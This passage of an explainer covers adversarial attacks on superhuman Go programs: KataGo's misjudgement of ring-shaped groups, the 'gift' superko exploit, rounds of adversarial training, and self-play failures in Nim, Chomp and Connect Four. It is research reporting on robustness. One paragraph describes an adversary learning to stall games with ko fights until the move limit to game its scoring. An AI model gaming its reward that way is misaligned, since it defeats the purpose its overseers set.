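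4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring has no escape, and the attacker captures it.

The attacker can also start from stones that already look dead and build the outer wall around them later. Capturing the ring brings these stones back to life.

Capturing a large ring can decide the game. If the ring and the area it controls cover 50 points, the capture moves those points from KataGo to the attacker and changes the score margin by 100. The attacker can therefore play badly almost everywhere else, as long as it keeps enough of the board for the capture to win the game.

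The project's *Game analysis* page follows one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% by move 9. At move 20, the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board. A human would normally count this group as dead. The adversary played most of its other stones near the edges, so KataGo became very strong in the centre.

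At move 74, the adversary began using the apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's group in the upper left, which formed a ring. This took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the group. The adversary won by 83.5 points.

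KataGo's own estimates show how late it recognises the danger. For most of such a game, it gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. In another game, with 4,096 visits, it went back and forth during a ko fight:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
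| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. Its own estimates changed much more gradually over the game.

The attack sometimes fails. In each of ten games that the adversary lost and the team examined, it still got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six of them, KataGo captured part of the outer wall or connected the ring to another group. These moves may not have been a deliberate defence, because they were also normal ways to finish a game with a large lead. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but did not do so in time, sometimes because its search treated KataGo as a player without look-ahead and predicted that KataGo would not defend.

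### Why more search helps only partly

In a ring fight, KataGo's search may have to read almost to the capture to detect the danger, because the network rates the earlier positions as good for KataGo. But the policy directs most of the search's visits to other parts of the board.

Wang and colleagues measured how far ahead KataGo had to look by counting the moves from its last chance to save the game to the capture. The distance averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo used less search, and 8.4 in games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo at 10 million visits. If each side has three plausible moves per turn, looking eight moves ahead instead of six raises the number of possible sequences from 729 to 6,561.

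A strong player on the team also chose ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. The team then gave it more:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary's falling win rate would not prove this without the test, because search might also help KataGo by leading it to build fewer rings or by making its moves harder for the adversary to predict.

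But these positions came from an older adversary that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. The team took five positions from games in which this adversary had beaten KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits for a single move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The positions were harder than a fair sample because they all came from games KataGo had lost, but a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

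The adversary needs little search of its own, because its advantage comes from having learned which positions KataGo misjudges. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more did not help.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The best evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, without affecting which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best next moves were. KataGo evaluated the positions with and without the ring very differently.

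The researchers then compared the network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Up to layer 25 of about 40, the activations for the two positions looked fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. When the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, these channels showed no unusual difference. The same channels also changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions.

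These channels are clearly linked to the mistake, but they may only pass on an error from an earlier layer. The newer network began to differ strongly from the older one around layer 21. The researchers did not run the stronger test of altering the channels directly to see whether the evaluation recovered.

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests how the network might count liberties. He compares a convolutional network, where information moves only from neighbour to neighbour, to a game of telephone. A natural way to count is for each stone to add its own liberties to the number it receives from one side and pass the total to the other. If a stone has one liberty and receives a count of three from the east, it passes four to the west.

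This works for a group that branches like a tree, because every message eventually reaches an end. In a ring, messages can keep going around, so the network may count a ring's 8 liberties as 16 after a second lap and 24 after a third. If the attacker's group has 10 liberties, the attacker should win the capturing race, but the network would predict a win for the ring. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they come up constantly and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

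The explainer's author doubted that miscounting fully explains the failure, because KataGo solves other problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles surrounded groups correctly unless the stones around them form a closed ring. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

Another reason to think miscounting is only part of the problem is that KataGo often misjudges the position even when a ring is close to capture. The network should not need to count then, because its inputs already mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Perhaps it also overrates the ring's eyes or its chances of escape.

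Eyes in a ring follow unusual rules. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a ring-shaped group can live with two such eyes, because the stones around each eye are also connected through the rest of the ring. Humans find this shape confusing too, but can usually understand it after a short explanation, whereas the network learns mainly from the examples in its training data.

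Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that even in those games, a method that overcounts is often right by luck, because many rings do have enough eyes or liberties. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

A capturing race can depend on the size of each group's eyes, liberties that both groups share, a ko, or a third or fourth group nearby. Self-play covers the ordinary combinations reasonably well. According to Wu, what KataGo learns from them does not carry over well enough to races involving a ring, which have just as many variations but far fewer examples. This would also explain why KataGo can misjudge ring fights that humans consider simple.

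It is unclear how much of the weakness comes from convolutions and how much from self-play. When Wang and colleagues published their attack, all the programs known to have the weakness used convolutional networks, so either could be the cause. They tried letting each convolution cover a larger neighbourhood, which did not help, but that network trained on old KataGo games instead of generating its own. A vision transformer tested later also had the weakness. Both explanations can be true, since a network whose architecture makes rings hard to learn will need more examples of them than self-play provides.

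### Other programs have the same weakness

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both used far more search than they need to play at a superhuman level. According to the project's *Transfer* page, Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF had 80,000.

These rates are low compared with 97%, but a novice should win essentially no games against either program. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top human would rank among the best 250 in the world. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

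The low rates probably reflect how closely the adversary had adapted to KataGo, since Wu found that ELF, Leela Zero and another program, MiniGo, all badly misjudge rings in test positions. An experienced player explains in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that the adversary often makes mistakes even after reaching a winning position. KataGo rarely takes advantage of them, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. Another program may choose differently between moves that look about equally good and happen to spoil the trap, without evaluating the ring any better.

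*Vision transformer*, another page on the project's site, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs vulnerable to ring attacks. A shared weakness is more worrying than one confined to a single network, because an attacker can develop the method on a public program and use it against a private one.

### People can use the attack too

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program and the strongest available on the server. He also captured the ring in the remaining game, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win.

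Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo needed two stones from KataGo to make their match roughly equal. With nine handicap stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. The extra stones made one part of the attack harder, because JBXKata005 had surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. It still failed to save its ring when it had several ways to do so.

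Human players are less reliable than the adversary at getting a program to complete the ring, because they have not memorised the program's habits over a million games. But once they reach a winning position, they tend to close off every escape, so their version of the trick should work better against unfamiliar programs.

According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers in August that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. The player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses, even if it started with nine extra stones. This closely resembles the ring attack. Ke, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said he would certainly have won if he had known about the weakness then. Nobody can check this because DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but it is plausible, since the programs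 known to share the weakness were built similarly.

### Whether "superhuman" still fits

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues for the claim in its title on the grounds that strong human players can now beat the best programs. Its critics reply that a computer found the winning strategy, using a substantial fraction of KataGo's own training computation, and that a human who needed millions of games against a simulated opponent to prepare for a match could hardly take all the credit. The author compares this to chess players who prepare with a computer. If the computer finds a flaw in the opponent's favourite opening and the player uses it, the player still wins the game.

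Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. Pelrine chose every move himself, so his wins show that a strong amateur can beat KataGo after learning the method, but not that humans would have discovered a reliable attack on their own. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier player who had exploited this weakness. Wu had noticed years before that Go programs misjudge rings, but nobody had shown that an opponent could produce those rings consistently.

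The usual evidence that KataGo is superhuman assumes that playing strength is transitive, and the adversary is a clear exception. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time, then added up rating differences between programs to estimate KataGo's strength. This put KataGo with 512 visits at around 4,500 Elo, more than 600 points above the top human. The estimate can still be a good guide to games against people who play normally.

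KataGo's results are therefore superhuman in ordinary play, where even Shin needed a handicap, but it does not play better than humans in every position. A player with a few months' experience could have saved some of the rings it lost.

In its report on Shin's match, 羊城晚报 observes that when a Go program leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent can be almost certain it has an answer ready. Strong players therefore tend to avoid fights with the program. This caution is usually sensible, but in a ring fight KataGo may be leaving the group alone because it has misjudged the danger.

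## Attempts to train the weakness away

A simple rule about passing stopped the first successful attack on KataGo. The ring attack has no equally simple patch, so the program has to learn to judge rings better. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Several of these researchers had worked on the original attack, and the team trained new adversaries by the same method.

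A program that trains against one fixed attacker soon beats that attacker, even if it hasn't become better at judging rings in general. Tseng and colleagues therefore froze each defended program and trained new adversaries against it. They measured how much computation a successful adversary needed and how far extra search helped the program recover. They also asked whether a person of ordinary skill could have avoided the loss by taking over the program's side at the right moment, a test that a program can fail even if it beats every human in normal games.

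### Starting games from ring positions

Before December 2022, KataGo already started some self-play games from unusual positions, including a difficult corner opening that early versions misplayed. That month the developers added hand-written positions based on the ring attack. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from them. Go players online then found more kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

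Although this share was small, KataGo probably played tens of thousands of games from ring positions between December 2022 and May 2024. The public run produced about 1.26 billion training positions in that period, or roughly 25 million games at its average of 50 positions per game.

This was enough to stop the original adversary. By May 2023 KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the site of the team behind the attack. But the researchers could adapt the adversary by training it further against the newer networks:

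| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | New adversary training, in GPU-days | Adversary's total training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 97% | | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 293 | 9% |

The adversary for May 2023 started from the original one, and both later adversaries started from the one for May 2023. The original adversary's share is 10% here and 14% in the earlier account because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The search settings are generous, since the researchers estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human on record.

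The win rates depend partly on how good each adversary was, so their rise does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. The adversary for the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against the December 2023 network won only 27%, despite almost four times as much new training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this earlier adversary had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

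This adversary played more narrowly than the original, whose rings varied in shape. It built nearly the same pattern inside every ring. An adversary needs only one version of the attack that works, so it could still win even though training on ring positions had probably blocked many others.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary to the training data. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May network. The researchers then trained the adversary in the last row of the table, which builds a larger, more elongated ring. They stopped training it while it was still improving, because games against deeper search were starting to require a lot of compute.

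Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo with the original method, also learned to copy the new attacks. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's site, he failed more than 20 times with the narrow version before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In that win, his last threat against the ring also put other valuable stones at risk of capture, so it looked like a normal move. The larger ring was much easier to copy, and he beat the same network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

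### The gift attack

The researchers also attacked the December 2023 network with an adversary trained from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned to build rings. They hoped it would learn a different strategy, and it did. The new adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, after about 6% as much training as KataGo.

The attack takes place next to one of the adversary's dead groups. KataGo adds a stone that gains it nothing and lets the adversary capture two stones at once. The adversary captures them with a single stone, which KataGo would normally take back. But taking it back would recreate the whole-board position from just before KataGo added its stone, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to make a second eye, which brings its dead group back to life.

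In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 344, one of these offers brought a large dead group back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The rule almost never affects which move is best. The same shape also comes up in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe and does so even in the rare case where it is not. One of KataGo's inputs marks moves that superko forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the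 stones away.

The danger is only two or three moves ahead, so search can usually find it. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo at 1 visit per move but failed at 256 and 512. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo did not give up the stones. The attack seems to work only when KataGo searches the area enough to choose the move that gives up the stones, but not enough to find what follows. In a ring fight, the attacker only has to keep KataGo searching elsewhere.

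This weakness probably existed before the ring training, since Wu found that older networks also misjudge positions from the gift games. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits, probably because the adversary had specialised in bringing about such positions against one particular network.

Wu also added gift positions to the training data in February 2024. The gift adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift adversary against that network, so it is unclear whether the added positions fixed the whole weakness or only the version this adversary exploited.

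The gift adversary also learned to exploit its own training by prolonging games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but were not. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. Penalizing these games more than any ordinary loss ended the stalling.

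### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added training positions after each attack became known. Tseng and colleagues made this a planned procedure, starting with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They repeated this nine times.

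KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It trained only on its own moves in the games against the adversary, so those games made up about 10% of the data. In earlier experiments, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when those games made up 20% or more of the data, and it learned the defence more slowly when they made up 5% or less.

The defence worked well against attacks KataGo had already been trained on. Each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating all the earlier ones, probably helped by training data that still included games from every previous round. Yet its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though each adversary's play was weak and repetitive.

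The researchers tested the final version of KataGo against three new adversaries. One came from a ninth round of attack training, which no further defence followed. They trained the other two without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo:

| Adversary | Total training, in GPU-days | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through all nine rounds | 7,337 | | 59% | 42% |
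| Started from the version that had not learned rings | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | |
| Started from the original ring attack | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | |

All three adversaries attack a ring, although the second started from a version that knew nothing about rings. The second adversary gets KataGo to join parts of the ring with pairs of stones that an opponent normally can't separate. Then it surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of these connections. KataGo defends the connection, which fills the ring's liberties, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. KataGo could instead capture one of the adversary's many stones that have only one liberty.

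The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that the nine rounds helped. The original adversary learned to beat the undefended network at that visit count, but training stalled for both new adversaries. Stalled training is still weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary also stalled before its win rate jumped. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits after training against no more than 512, so some attacks survive deep search.

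These adversaries normally use 600 visits, but searching more than KataGo is not the only reason they win. Without any search, the two new adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of their games when KataGo used 512 visits.

Over successive rounds, the adversary kept a small living group inside the ring, then a very large one, later one with kos, and finally a tiny diamond of stones. A human could beat all of these in much the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo's training did not give it a defence that carried over as easily from one variation to the next.

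Over the nine rounds, attack training took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for defence training. The amount of computation that attacks required limited the experiment. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversary did poorly once KataGo used 16 or more visits, so the next round of defence had only a weak opponent to learn from. Those versions of KataGo were still vulnerable, and the final adversary beat them too.

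KataGo also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The final version was about 107 Elo weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits and lost 66% of the games between them, though it remained far stronger than any human. The games against adversaries may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the setup simple, including handicap games and the mix of fast and full searches.

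### A vision transformer

Both methods changed KataGo's training games but kept its convolutional network. If convolutions cause the weakness by passing information only between neighbouring points, a network without them might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches. They trained it from random weights, only on its own self-play games.

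The transformer network learned more slowly than a convolutional one, but reached a professional level. The researchers estimated that its rating was just below the highest human rating on record at 32,768 visits per move and above it at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it misplayed a difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo, which used convolutional networks, had also misplayed after learning through self-play. KataGo's developers had fixed the problem by training from chosen starting positions, which the transformer's training did not include.

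Transformers had the same weakness with rings. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

A test on a smaller board counts against the explanation that the transformer, with only 16 layers, was too shallow to follow a ring across a full board. The researchers composed an 11 × 11 position in which Black was winning, where the whole ring should have been easier to follow. At 512 visits, the transformer still gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. With more search, at 2,048 visits, it evaluated the original position correctly. A much deeper transformer might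 still do better.

The transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and showed no sign of losing to it less often as further training made it stronger. A small convolutional network trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more resistant.

The experiment shows that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program trained only against opponents like itself may rarely explore unusual groups. But they did not train a comparable transformer by another method, so they cannot tell whether the cause is self-play or a more general difficulty that neural networks have with rings. Adapting the adversary for this attack took almost three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer, and the adversary's total training took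 more than four times as much.

### A hybrid network

Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They compared a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block convolutional network. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play.

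The main test used positions from 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo, each taken after a ring had formed. Each network played 720 new games against the adversary, 30 from each position.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the ring attack | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Average squared error in judging who would own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
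| Score against four older KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The hybrid lost about a third as many games as the convolutional network. Some of this may reflect its greater overall strength, but the ownership test measures its judgement of rings directly. In that test, +1 means Black will own a point and −1 means White will. A completely confident mistake has a squared error of 4, while answering 0, for complete uncertainty, always has an error of 1. The hybrid's average of 1.07 is much better than the convolutional network's 2.58, but no better than answering 0 every time. The hybrid may have judged most rings well and been confidently wrong about a few.

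Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid. KataGo's ring training and the nine rounds of defence also looked successful against old adversaries, but much less so after the attacker adapted. Ju and colleagues' 23.91% cannot be compared with the vision transformer's 2.5%, because the transformer's games began on an empty board and the adversary first had to get the transformer to build a ring.

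The result complicates the case against self-play, because the convolutional network trained only on human games and still misjudged rings badly. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than whether the training games come from humans or self-play.

### How much protection the defences provide

Neither kind of adversarial training has taught KataGo a general rule for judging rings, even after many games in which a ring decided the result. A small change in the ring or the stones inside it can make the defence fail again. But developers who know about an attack can nearly eliminate it with little effort.

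Both can be true because, as Wu has pointed out, ring fights vary so much. Ten yes-or-no features of a ring would give 1,024 combinations, and many features have more than two values. An adversary needs to find only one combination that KataGo misjudges, and after that it has little incentive to find others. Wu therefore thinks the particular variant an adversary settles on means little.

It is still unclear whether training on enough examples could eventually solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues think it might, because defence takes little compute and a faster way to find attacks would let developers train against many more of them. Wu is more doubtful and expects some unusual combination to remain however many examples developers add. The experiments so far fit his view better, but nine rounds, several of them with weak adversaries, are too few to rule out the more hopeful view.

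Evidence is mixed on whether defence makes attacks need more training. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute behind the study, states that new attacks need more training than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The nine rounds support this. In the first, the adversary got up to opponents with 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days of training. In the ninth, it got only to 512 visits after 1,005 GPU-days, although the researchers also set a stricter standard for moving on. But on KataGo's main run, the latest successful attack needed the least new training. It took 293 GPU-days, or about five weeks on eight GPUs, for someone who already has the earlier adversary.

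Defence takes few resources, but this helps only if the program can keep learning. If the program is frozen, its developers cannot respond to a new attack until they release a new version. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update itself while opponents are probing it, or training it with the population and equilibrium methods used in other games, but they tested neither approach.

The protection therefore depends on who is attacking. Someone copying moves from an old ring game will probably fail against a recent KataGo network. In these experiments, teams that could run the network privately and train an adversary against it succeeded every time, at least at low search settings. A skilled human who studies the resulting games can sometimes repeat the attack without a computer.

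### The weakness in 2026

In a podcast conversation that Go Magic published in edited form in March 2026, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because nobody knows how to make a network reliable across all the variations.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. A larger convolutional network appeared that month, but they did not test it because their software would have needed more work. KataGo's public run moved to transformers in August 2026. No one appears to have published a test of these transformers on ring positions or an attempt to train an adversary against them.

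The 2024 vision transformer received about a seventieth of the training computation of the May 2024 KataGo network and never trained on chosen ring positions, so its failure is weak evidence about KataGo's current networks. The hybrid's results suggest that transformer blocks can help, but not that they are enough. Researchers could start by testing the current networks on existing ring positions. Even if the networks judged all of those correctly, a newly trained adversary might still find a ring that they misjudge.

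## Games where self-play misses the winning rule

Nobody can calculate perfect play on a full-sized Go board, so nobody can list all the rings that KataGo misjudges. In some simpler games, a computer can find every winning move, so researchers can measure a self-play program's errors exactly. One of these games is Nim, whose winning rule takes a few minutes to learn. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. With seven heaps of counters, the network picked the right move about as often as a random player would.

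### Nim and its winning rule

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary, one above the other. Under each column, write 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the nim-sum. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

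| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010 in binary, or 2. The player to move wins by leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the twos column, so the winning move cuts it from 3 (011) to 1 (001). This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0.

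The opponent must now change one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Turning that 1 into a 0 shrinks the heap, whatever happens in the columns to its right. The empty board also has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps restoring 0 takes the last counter.

Nim is an impartial game because both players have the same moves available in every position, unlike in Go and chess, where each player has their own stones or pieces. Sprague and Grundy's theorem shows that every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number, and the player to move is losing if that number is 0. This makes Nim a natural test case for finite impartial games, although Grundy numbers can be very hard to calculate in other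 games.

### Why parity gives almost no partial credit

The nim-sum depends on the parity of each column, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. If the last uncounted digit in a column is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the column is equally likely to be odd or even, so a player who has counted all the other digits knows no more about its parity than at the start. In Go, by contrast, someone who can see most of the board usually has a good idea of who is ahead.

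A network usually improves by finding features that make its predictions slightly better, then refining them. With parity, a network that considers most of the heaps may predict no better than one that ignores them all. Errors in the training labels make the problem worse. Zhou and Riis found in earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings. Self-play produces many wrong labels at first because weak players often lose from winning positions.

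### Where learning broke down

Zhou and Riis used an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Such a network can in principle keep track of parity as it reads. They trained it on three boards:

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Rating against earlier versions | Policy's choice of winning moves | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
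| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | Rose quickly | Much better than random | 90% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Rose more slowly | Smaller advantage over random | Above 60% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 100 | Flat after about 420 rounds | Almost the same as random | About 50% |

On all three boards, the network kept getting better at predicting its training labels, but with seven heaps this hardly improved its moves. Zhou and Riis think the network was memorising positions that came up often.

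The policy results are better evidence than the value figures. On the five-heap board, 3,456 of the 3,840 positions are wins for the player to move, so a network that predicted a win for every position would also score 90% on value, but it could not find the winning moves with a similar shortcut.

Two further experiments help locate the fault. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. With the same training, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, although its value accuracy was similar. The loop had therefore produced useful policy labels that the network failed to learn from. However, a table would not work on large boards, because it stores nothing useful about a position until the program visits it.

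They then changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, to save as many turns as possible. The network learned this within ten rounds, so a basic fault in the program is unlikely. The result is weaker evidence about parity, because "always take one" is easier to learn than most rules.

### Champions and experts

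Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert plays correctly in every position that legal play can reach.

They illustrate the difference with a board that has one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, which leaves an even number of single counters that the players must take one by one. A program that had memorised this opening move would be a champion. An expert would also need to know that with a heap of 2 and 57 heaps of 1, the winning move is to take only one counter from the heap of 2. To choose correctly in general, the program has to know whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

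Zhou and Riis's definition of a champion covers every possible opponent, but they measured progress towards that level by Elo ratings against the program's own earlier versions, which is a much weaker test. By their definition, KataGo was not a champion either when the ring-building adversary beat it from an empty board.

### Chomp and Connect Four, move by move

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses exact solvers to check self-play programs in Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp is an impartial game played on a grid. Players take turns picking a square and removing the rectangle between it and the bottom-right corner, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Nobody knows a simple winning rule for rectangular boards in general, so the solver calculates Grundy numbers by working through the possible continuations.

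In Chomp, a move counted as correct if it left the opponent in a losing position, and the researchers skipped positions with no winning move. The Connect Four test was stricter and counted a winning move as a mistake if a faster win was available, because its solver also scores how soon a player can win.

Kong and colleagues compared the plain AlphaZero-style loop with two variants. One, which they tested only on Chomp, gave the network the last three positions instead of just the current one. The other added a term to the loss:

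λ × (−Σ q(a) log p(a))

where p is the network's policy, q puts nearly all its probability on the solver's best moves, and λ sets the weight of the term. The solver influenced training but did not guide the search. KataGo's extra targets, such as who owns each point, come from its own finished games, whereas these labels require a program that already plays perfectly.

Training lasted 10 rounds in Chomp and 20 in Connect Four, with 700 games per round and 800 visits per move. The researchers repeated each run three times and checked 60 full games per version, plus a small sample of positions reached by random moves:

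| Game | Version | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| | Three positions | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| | Solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| | Three positions | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| | Solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
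| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| | Solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

On both Chomp boards in the table, the plain program began every game with a losing move. It played better near the end, when few squares were left. In Connect Four, it made its first mistake around the second move on average, and solver labels delayed this to around the sixth.

The plain program did better on square Chomp boards, where a simple rule exists. In the recorded games, it took the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which left one row and one column of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortened one, the program shortened the other to match. This is Nim with two equal heaps, so the program only had to compare two lengths.

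Solver labels recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in Chomp but less than a third of it in Connect Four's full games. The program for the 10 × 11 board fits the description of a champion that is not yet an expert, because it made no mistakes from the normal start but missed a winning move in 6 of 35 random positions.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the plain loop's training signal is too weak. In the plain program's Connect Four games, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver judged lost for that player. Training would give these positions the wrong value label. Better move choices did not reduce this problem, since the share was 17% with solver labels.

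### How this differs from the ring attack

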